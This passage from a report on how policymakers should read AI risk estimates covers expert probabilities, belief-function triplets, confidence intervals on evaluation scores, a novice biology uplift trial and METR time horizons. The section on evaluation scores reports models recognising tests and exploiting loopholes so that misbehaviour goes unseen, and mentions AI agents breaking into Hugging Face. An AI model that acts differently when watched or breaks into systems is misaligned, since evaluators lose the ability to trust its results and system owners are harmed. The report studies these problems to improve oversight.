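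The effect of rounding was less clear near zero, where most estimates of extinction by AI lie. When Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into seven equal parts, the lowest ran from 0 to 14%, so the tournament's 3% and 0.38% would both have become 7%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding in that range made the average Brier score 3.4% worse but the median slightly better. On the logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced certainty more, rounding improved both the average and the median. Superforecasters lost a lot of accuracy from rounding in this range, so some people can distinguish small probabilities of political events over a few months, but nobody has shown that anyone can do this for AI catastrophe by 2100.

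Friedman and colleagues also compared a precise forecast with a coarser version of the same forecast. Officials can use that comparison to decide how to record a judgment that somebody is able to make. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can make such a judgment about AI catastrophe, and rounding 3% to "very unlikely" would not address their objection.

### Unreliable estimates and low risk

If the estimates are unreliable, the low ones are too. LeCun's near-zero estimate has no better reference class than Yampolskiy's 99%, and neither the superforecasters nor the AI experts had a tested theory to consult. An official who concludes from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that the danger is small is still relying on an unsupported estimate.

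Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". That tests a policy only at the low end of the range. A cautious government would also ask whether the policy would be adequate if the risk were high, and some policies that pass the first test might fail the second. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. To support that, they would need a way to judge how likely extinction is with and without restrictions, which they say nobody has.

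They defend the asymmetry by arguing that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify doing so. A government may reasonably accept that principle, but it only determines who has to make the case, not how large the danger is. People who would suffer in a disaster also have a claim on the government, and they could ask it to justify leaving them exposed.

Wide uncertainty can even raise the figure that enters a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose a minister thinks it equally plausible that the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% and that it is 10%. The average is

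0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 5%

and almost all of it comes from the higher estimate. Lowering the smaller figure to one in a billion would hardly change the result, but doubling the larger one would double it. The equal weights are as much a guess as the estimates, and anyone who can persuade the minister to take a very high estimate seriously can push the average up. Yet a minister who rounded the risk down to zero because experts disagree would be ignoring the half of the calculation that matters most. And a briefing that gave only the 5% would look the same as one from an adviser who had good evidence that the chance was 5%.

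## Separating ignorance from chance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes that experts report two numbers, belief and plausibility, alongside a probability, so that policymakers can tell a well-supported 5% from a guess. Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility measures how possible the claim remains given the evidence against it.

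### A die with three hidden faces

Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn gives three reasonable answers to the question of how strongly to expect a star on the next roll:

- You know of only one star, so your belief in a star is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Two faces are certainly blank, but the other four could all have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or about 67%.
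- One of the three faces you have seen has a star. If the hidden faces are like the visible ones, the probability of a star is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility is 3/6, the share of faces you haven't seen. If you looked at every face, all three numbers would be equal. You still couldn't predict the roll, but your remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric. Lohn argues that chance matters most for events such as computer break-ins, which happen often enough for people to collect statistics, while ignorance matters most for AI catastrophes.

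In the theory of belief functions, belief in a claim and belief in its opposite need not add up to one, as probabilities must. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, you have a belief of 0.8 in the man's guilt but 0 in his innocence, because an unreliable witness's accusation isn't evidence either way. The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced the mathematics in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a theory of evidence in 1976. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) reports later applications in medicine, defence, finance and climate change.

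### What 25% can mean

Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one, [C, N, I]. C is how certain the expert is of a catastrophe, N is how certain the expert is that there will be none, and I is ignorance. Then

belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and the last formula gives (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3.

In one forecasting study, a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%. Lohn shows that very different triplets produce this figure. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe unlikely, with belief and plausibility both at 0.25. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing, with belief at 0.001 and plausibility at 0.997, but the probability is still 25% (0.001/0.004).

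A sceptical group in the same study put the chance at 0.1%, 250 times lower. Lohn points out that both groups could still have the same belief in catastrophe. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about how much evidence there is against one. Nobody asked either group for triplets, but Lohn infers from their stated reasons that they probably disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe too.

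### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Before combining their views, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If they are pure ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The experts are then like two unreliable witnesses who accuse the same man. The combined belief is the chance that at least one of them is reliable:

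1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32

Neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, so the plausibility is 1.

If the experts instead assign all their remaining belief to no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the matching entries gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence points to a catastrophe and the other's against it.

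Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, so belief is 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief stays at 0.03 but plausibility rises to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, consider Yager's rule a more honest representation of the evidence because it doesn't hide the conflict.

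Lohn also works through a case where the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance. The table shows all the results.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
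| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The choice matters more with a larger panel. If ten experts each assign 15% of their belief to a catastrophe and leave the other 85% uncommitted, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief in catastrophe of 1 − 0.85^10, or about 0.80. If they instead assign the 85% to no catastrophe, the rule gives about 3 in 100 million.

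Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI researchers mostly read the same papers, so combining their estimates this way counts the same evidence many times. For experts who interpret shared evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's numbers to a power, multiplies them across experts, and rescales the results to add up to one. With two equally weighted experts, the power is one half. In the 30% reliability case, this gives a belief of 0.052, between the experts' figures of 0.045 and 0.06.

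### Problems with the numbers

Lohn's probability formula leaves out ignorance, as he acknowledges in a footnote. That is reasonable for the die if the faces you have seen are a fair sample of all six. But what researchers know about AI is not a random sample of all there is to know, and a tiny amount of evidence can determine the formula's answer. In [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the 25% comes entirely from the first two numbers, which make up 0.4% of the total. Reducing the second number, N, to 0.001 would raise the probability to 50%, and reducing it to zero would raise it to 100%, although the expert would still know almost nothing.

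Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, reject this kind of conversion because it "would disregard all information" in the unknown part. The conversion is also undefined for someone who is completely ignorant, because C + N is then zero. A common alternative splits the ignorance evenly between the outcomes. For the second triplet, this gives 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499, or about 50% instead of 25%.

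An even split is arbitrary too. In *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, Denœux (2026) points out that the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. If an analyst lists extinction and permanent loss of control as separate catastrophes, two of the three outcomes are catastrophes, and an even split would raise the probability of catastrophe to about 67% without any new evidence.

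Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results when experts disagree strongly. Sentz and Ferson describe an example by Lotfi Zadeh, in which one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion. Each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so the rule discards the conflict and gives the tumour a belief of 1. Yager's rule would give it 0.0001 and count nearly everything else as ignorance.

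A plausibility of 99.7% could alarm a minister who takes it to mean "almost certain". But anyone who knew nothing about a danger would have to give it a plausibility of 100%. Also reporting the plausibility of the opposite outcome would help. For the second triplet, the plausibility of no catastrophe is 99.9%, so together the two figures mean that the expert can rule out hardly anything.

Lohn recognises most of these problems. He calls the varied results of the combination rules "an important shortcoming", and he writes that triplets, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable. Analysts have had more practice with probabilities, so triplets may be less accurate. But he thinks it may be easier to judge whether an expert is reliable than whether a prediction is true. He also expects that large plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy, but does not discuss how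 a reader might misunderstand them.

His main reply is that the change is meant to make experts and policymakers clearer about what they mean, not to improve accuracy. He would keep asking for probabilities, and policymakers would only add two questions, about how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Experts can answer both in words, so the questions are useful even if nobody trusts the arithmetic.

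### Pearl's objections

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, as agreeing that it offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, goes on to argue that the available ways of combining evidence can't use this richness, and that belief is a poor basis for decisions.

In a message to other researchers titled *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, Pearl (1999) argues that belief measures something decision makers rarely need. Belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which is different from the probability that the claim is true, and Pearl calls the name "somewhat misleading". An engineer deciding whether to replace a part wants to know how likely it is to be faulty, and may replace it long before anyone can prove that it is. Similarly, a minister deciding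 on a safeguard against AI wants to know how likely the harm is, and may act before anyone can prove that it will happen.

Pearl also denies that the gap between belief and plausibility reliably measures ignorance. He uses a puzzle in which a court will convict one of three prisoners, each with a chance of 1/3. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the others who will go free. If the court will convict the first prisoner, the jailer can name either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. After he names the second prisoner, the first prisoner's chance of conviction could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. But Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of exactly 1/2, which leaves no gap even though nobody knows how the jailer would choose.

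The rule also gives 1/2 if the jailer names the third prisoner. So the first prisoner's belief that he will be convicted rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever prisoner the jailer names. An official who reasoned this way might pay for a study of AI risk knowing in advance that every possible result would make them think a catastrophe more likely.

Pearl sees the best use for these numbers in describing a new piece of evidence, which the reader then combines with what they already thought. In this method, the plausibilities show how well the evidence fits each outcome. If a minister thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% and then hears from the expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the new probability is

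(0.01 × 0.997) / (0.01 × 0.997 + 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.01

A minister who started at 30% would likewise stay at about 30%. The expert has given neither of them a reason to change their mind, but they could not have known that from a report of "25%".

### Intervals and strength of knowledge

Experts can also express their ignorance by giving a range of probabilities. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to read a statement that an AI model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information. The assessor thinks this is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as one head in one toss, but won't commit to a figure in between. This range describes a person's judgment, unlike a confidence interval.

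A probability interval can match the range from belief to plausibility, as it does for the half-seen die, where both run from 1/6 to 4/6. But Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always limits on a probability, especially after someone has combined the opinions of experts who disagree.

Intervals also handle "if" statements better. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a major cyberattack at 90% if a company releases a model and 70% if it doesn't, but has no idea what the company will do. The overall chance must be between 70% and 90%, which an interval can express. Pearl shows that a common way of expressing such judgments as beliefs gives 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, which is lower than either figure.

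An interval shows how far the probability might be from a single estimate, but not why. It may be wide because the data are poor or because the estimate depends on a doubtful assumption. The ends of the interval are also judgments, and an expert who knows very little may have to give an interval too wide to help with a decision.

The risk scientist Terje Aven recommends reporting a probability together with a strength-of-knowledge rating. An assessor considers the data, methods and assumptions behind the probability, then rates that knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. Wilson and colleagues stress that even a careful assessment of a poorly understood danger should receive a weak rating, because the rating describes the available knowledge and not the quality of the assessor's work. Like the IPCC's confidence scale, the rating keeps the quality of the evidence separate from the probability.

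The table compares the formats for two dice that both give a probability of 1/3. The ratings in the last row are illustrative.

| Format | All six faces seen, two with stars | Three faces seen, one with a star |
|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Belief and plausibility | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/6 and 4/6 |
| Interval of probabilities | 1/3 exactly | 1/6 to 4/6 |
| Probability and strength of knowledge | 1/3, strong | 1/3, weak |

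The rating is the easiest of these to put in a sentence, but it doesn't show how far off the probability might be. A minister who reads "25%, weak knowledge" can't tell whether 1% or 80% would also be reasonable. An author could report the interval and the rating together, because the interval shows the range of reasonable probabilities and the rating describes the strength of the knowledge behind them.

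### What officials have been shown

A low confidence rating has influenced at least one major decision, according to Michael Hayden, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) retells his account of briefing President George W. Bush in 2007 about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had little doubt that it was part of a weapons programme, but his analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts, so he reported the conclusion with "low confidence". Bush replied that this made a pre-emptive strike hard to justify, and decided against one. Hayden's high probability alone might have supported a strike.

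Friedman and Zeckhauser also came closest to testing these formats on officials. They surveyed 223 national security officials, recruited through the National War College, about high-stakes decisions. The experiment covered three aspects of confidence: how reliable the evidence was, how widely reasonable opinions varied, and how much new information might change the estimate. Each affected the officials' evaluations differently. The reliability of the evidence resembles a strength-of-knowledge rating, and the spread of reasonable opinions resembles an interval, so the result suggests that officials can use both kinds of information.

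The experiment did not test belief and plausibility, and nobody appears to have tested them on officials. In *Using belief functions to represent degrees of belief*, Curley and Golden (1994) noted little experimental evidence for the theory's claimed advantages, and studied whether people could learn what the numbers meant. In *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, Curley (2007) had participants use the numbers to judge evidence in imaginary legal cases. Those participants learned about the numbers before producing their own, whereas a minister would usually first see them in somebody else's report.

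Wilson and colleagues report some agreement among risk specialists that a strength-of-knowledge rating is more informative and trustworthy than other ways of qualifying a probability. But they also say the best way to communicate risk is still an open question. No one has compared these formats by asking officials how much they think experts know about AI risk.

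## What an evaluation score supports

Evaluation scores rest on better evidence than experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because testers watch a model attempt actual tasks and other people can repeat the test. But a score only measures how a model did on one set of tasks, and a minister usually needs to know whether the model is dangerous. Judging that from the score takes several inferences, each of which can go wrong.

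Suppose a company asks a new model 100 written questions about laboratory biology, and it answers 94 correctly. A legislator concludes from this that the model makes a biological attack more likely. The table divides that inference into smaller claims, each of which goes further than the one above it.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The model answered 94 of these 100 questions correctly | The marking was right |
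| It would answer about 94% of all such questions correctly | The 100 questions are a fair sample |
| No user could get much more out of it | The testers got its best performance |
| It can guide someone through laboratory work | Written questions call for the same ability |
| It makes an attack more likely | Attackers would use it, and they lack this ability now |

### From 100 questions to all such questions

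The usual 95% confidence interval for 94 correct answers out of 100 is

0.94 ± 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 100) ≈ 0.94 ± 0.047

or about 89% to 99%. The approximation is a little off for scores this close to 100%, and a better method (the Wilson interval) gives 88% to 97%. Either way, the uncertainty is roughly five points in each direction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that developers rarely published such intervals for question-and-answer tests, and recommended printing the number of questions and the standard error with every score.

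A five-point margin can matter a great deal to a reader who cares about failures. If the 94 were dangerous requests that a model refused, its failure rate would be 6%, with an interval from about 1% to 11%, so the highest plausible rate is around eight times the lowest. "94% safe" and "fails 6% of the time" describe the same result, but the first sounds much more precisely measured.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. If last year's model refused 90 of 100 requests and this year's refused 94, the improvement is 4 points, give or take 7.5. Giving both models the same requests helps, because Miller's method of comparing results request by request then cancels out some of the luck. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the margin shrinks to about 5.4 points, which is still too wide to show that the new model is safer.

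The usual formula breaks down when a model never fails, because it gives an interval of zero width. Statisticians instead look for the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce a clean record. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

which is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be about 1%, since a model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300, or 5%, chance of getting through all of them. If people send that model a million similar requests a day, it would fail 10,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

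All of this requires the trials to be independent, and test items often aren't. If the 300 trials are 30 scenarios, each reworded ten times, and a model that handles one wording always handles the other nine, the testers have learned about only 30 scenarios. The rule of three then gives a limit of 10% instead of 1%.

Real tests fall between these extremes. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. The standard error was 0.44 points when this was ignored and 1.34 points, about three times as much, when it was taken into account. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions.

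Grading adds another source of error, because testers often use a second AI model to grade the answers, and changing that model or its instructions can change the score. Messing (2026) calculated in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that in tests of safety and political ideology, the standard errors people normally report were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct confidence intervals would be two to three times as wide. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around a score that partly reflects the choice of grader.

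### From the testers' prompts to the best a user could do

Under-elicitation means testers fail to bring out everything a model can do. They may give it poor instructions, leave out tools it needs, or stop it too soon. This matters most when a low score on a dangerous ability reassures people, because someone with more time or skill might later get a much higher score from the same model.

A model's score depends partly on how much computing power it may use while working on an answer. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models work through more intermediate steps produced particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A tester on a tight budget can therefore underestimate what the same model will do for a user who spends more.

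METR tries to avoid this in its tests of AI agents. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a model on a small practice set, choose the software that connects it to its tools, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. After the main test, they check whether the model had enough computing budget. The process takes at least one to two weeks, but once a model is public, thousands of people can spend months finding better ways to use it.

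Users can also retry a task when a model fails. If a model completes a harmful task in only 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). But retrying helps only on some tasks. METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results, and an average success rate doesn't show whether an attacker's task is one of them.

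Some tests are too easy to find a model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment rested partly on past trends and on a small amount of information from Anthropic, so an official who took it for a test result would misunderstand the evidence.

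A model's behaviour may also change when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of test tasks and always behaves well on those. Testers would see misbehaviour in 0.2% of trials. They would have a 0.998^300, or about 55%, chance of seeing 300 clean trials and concluding that the failure rate is below about 1%, although it is 2% in real use.

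Running more trials would not fix this, because it would only measure the 0.2% more precisely. Testers need to make the test harder to recognise or watch what the model does after release. Test recognition might explain why the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had reasonable alignment scores, but Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony doesn't establish that.

Both problems can make the risk higher than a reassuring score suggests. An alarming score can also be wrong, for instance if the model saw the questions during training or if ordinary users cannot get the same performance from it as expert testers did.

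### From the task to the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A driving test made up only of written questions about road signs would have low construct validity as a measure of driving ability, even with 10,000 questions and a tiny margin of error.

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025), gives policymakers a way to check claims based on evaluations. The reader works out exactly what someone is claiming, finds out what they tested, and then asks whether the test supports the claim. A claim about a construct, meaning something abstract such as intelligence, takes much more evidence than a claim about something testers can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic.

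Salaudeen and colleagues apply the method to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. It gives less support to the claim that the model can answer specialist scientific questions in general, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions.

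Some developers go further and cite GPQA as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues find that claim largely unsupported. Supporting it would take tests of many kinds of reasoning, comparisons with other established measures, and evidence that the skill carries over to problems outside science. They describe their ratings as subjective, and another expert might rate this claim more generously. But even a score of 100% would measure only how well a model answers the kinds of questions GPQA includes.

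The brief also separates construct validity from four related properties of a test:

- Content validity is whether the test covers all the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity is whether its results agree with a measure that people already trust.
- External validity is whether the results hold in other settings.
- Consequential validity is whether the test's designers have considered what happens when people act on the results.

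External validity is a particular concern for the 94 biology questions. A question written by a biologist already contains the right technical terms and states the problem, whereas a beginner with a failed experiment may not know what to ask.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The index may still rank models correctly, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough for a particular job.

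Even a fairly concrete figure can be hard to apply. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", a measure of how often a model makes things up. They object that people who cite such figures rarely explain what the 11% is a share of, who was using the model, or under what conditions. A hospital and a school could get very different rates from the same model.

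### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can skip some of these inferences by testing people instead of models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance over eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

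The researchers chose the models partly because they had done well on biology tests. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. If high scores translated directly into practical help for beginners, the group with AI should have done clearly better.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean AI made no difference.

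If 66 people in 1,000 would succeed with the internet alone, the low end of this interval, a ratio of 0.24, means that AI cuts that number to 16, and the high end, 2.62, means that AI raises it to about 173. The trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate, but a minister who hears that AI "made no significant difference" may think the trial showed that AI doesn't help.

The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes in either group, about 13 people in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

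The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in the study, including measuring liquids and RNA. This analysis suggested that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Their statistical model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

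Other results also point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. It was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Someone could accurately report this trial as "AI did not help novices complete the work" or as "AI improved novices' chances by 40%", but either version would leave a legislator more certain than the trial justifies.

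The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Although everyone had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, which could have helped them find out what was going wrong. However, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches things that written instructions don't.

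Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Developers have since released much more capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and beginners have had more practice with AI. A trial of the newer models could find a larger effect. Until someone runs one, the 2025 result is not a reliable upper limit on how much those models help beginners.

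The trial could also overstate the danger in some respects. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. In a real attack, someone would have to want to do harm and then manage all of that without being caught. Models that convert test scores into expected losses need a number for each of these conditions.

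### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is easy to picture because it is based on how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.

To calculate it, METR had skilled people complete as many of its tasks as possible under timed conditions and estimated the length of the others. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

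chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post (tdo, 2025), quotes METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, less than a fifth of the 50% figure. Following the curve to 99% would give about half a minute, but METR doesn't report that figure because its tasks can't support it.

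The intervals around time-horizon estimates are very wide. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper explained this range and had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Yet a figure given to the minute can lead readers to assume it is known that precisely, as exact numbers did in the experiments on precision.

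The interval for the next model, Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Long tasks are expensive to create, so METR has few of them. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original set, although the leading models' horizons were in that range for much of 2025. METR later enlarged the set, but it soon had too few long tasks for newer models again. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long.

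Because there are so few long tasks, the estimate also depends on choices unrelated to the model. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Leaving out the publicly available tasks, which would have been a reasonable choice, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of results had a large influence on the estimate.

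Because of how the curve is fitted, better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed its midpoint towards longer tasks.

METR's intervals allow for the choice of tasks, but not for errors in its figures for how long people need to do them. When METR's staff estimated a task's length, about 80% of their estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. METR thinks correcting for these errors might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction of 60% or none at all.

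The trend is much more reliable than the figure for any one model. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours since 2019, and METR put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. At that rate, overestimating a model's horizon by a factor of two would make the estimated date at which AI reaches a given level only about half a year too early. An official can therefore be fairly confident that AI has improved very quickly at these tasks, even without knowing whether a particular model's horizon is 5 hours or 20.

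METR has repeatedly tried to correct misunderstandings of the chart. The two hours in a two-hour horizon describe the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a company can hand over every task shorter than two hours, because the model would still fail many of them, and some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

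The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a follow-up study, METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. The human times come from skilled contractors who were new to each project, and someone who already knew the project might finish sooner. Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, has said people overinterpret the chart in several ways.

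How far the results apply to ordinary research is still disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an analysis by the commentator Naam (2026), compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures from OpenAI and Google for their internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but part of it may arise because Naam estimated METR-style horizons from other test scores, and the companies may also count success differently.

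In November 2026, METR released new results that included longer tasks and tasks requiring judgment. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve rapidly at some tasks, but that models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

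### From a time horizon to "reliably"

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, states in its opening pages for policymakers that agents can "reliably complete some tasks" on which a human programmer would spend "about half an hour". A year earlier, the figure was under 10 minutes. The report gives no source in that sentence, but half an hour is close to METR's 80% horizon for the leading models of late 2025. The table compares the report's wording with what METR measures.

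| Bengio and colleagues' wording | METR's measure |
|---|---|
| "Reliably" | Success 80% of the time, or one failure in five |
| "Some tasks" | Self-contained technical tasks that a computer can score |
| "A human programmer" | A skilled contractor who is new to the project |
| "About half an hour" | A point on a fitted curve, such as 25 minutes for GPT-5 |

Bengio and colleagues handled much of this well. They rounded the number, wrote "some tasks" instead of "tasks", and added that leading systems still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. Their comparison with the previous year also relies on the trend, which is the best-supported part of METR's work.

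The weakest part of the claim is the word "reliably", which would mean an 80% success rate if the figure comes from METR. Few people would call a car reliable if it failed to start one morning in five. A minister who took the word at face value would then overestimate how much work a department could safely hand over to AI. At a 50% success rate, the same model's figure would be more than two hours, but readers can't tell from the sentence which rate was used.

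For someone worried about misuse, the longer figure may be more relevant. A company that automates its accounts needs the work to be right nearly every time, but a criminal trying to break into a computer network can fail many times and still get in. A writer who chooses the 80% horizon to avoid exaggerating AI's abilities may therefore understate how much it can help an attacker.

The number also went out of date quickly. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, and in its March analysis it estimated the model's 80% horizon at more than an hour, at least twice the figure policymakers had just received.

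## Turning test results into estimates of harm

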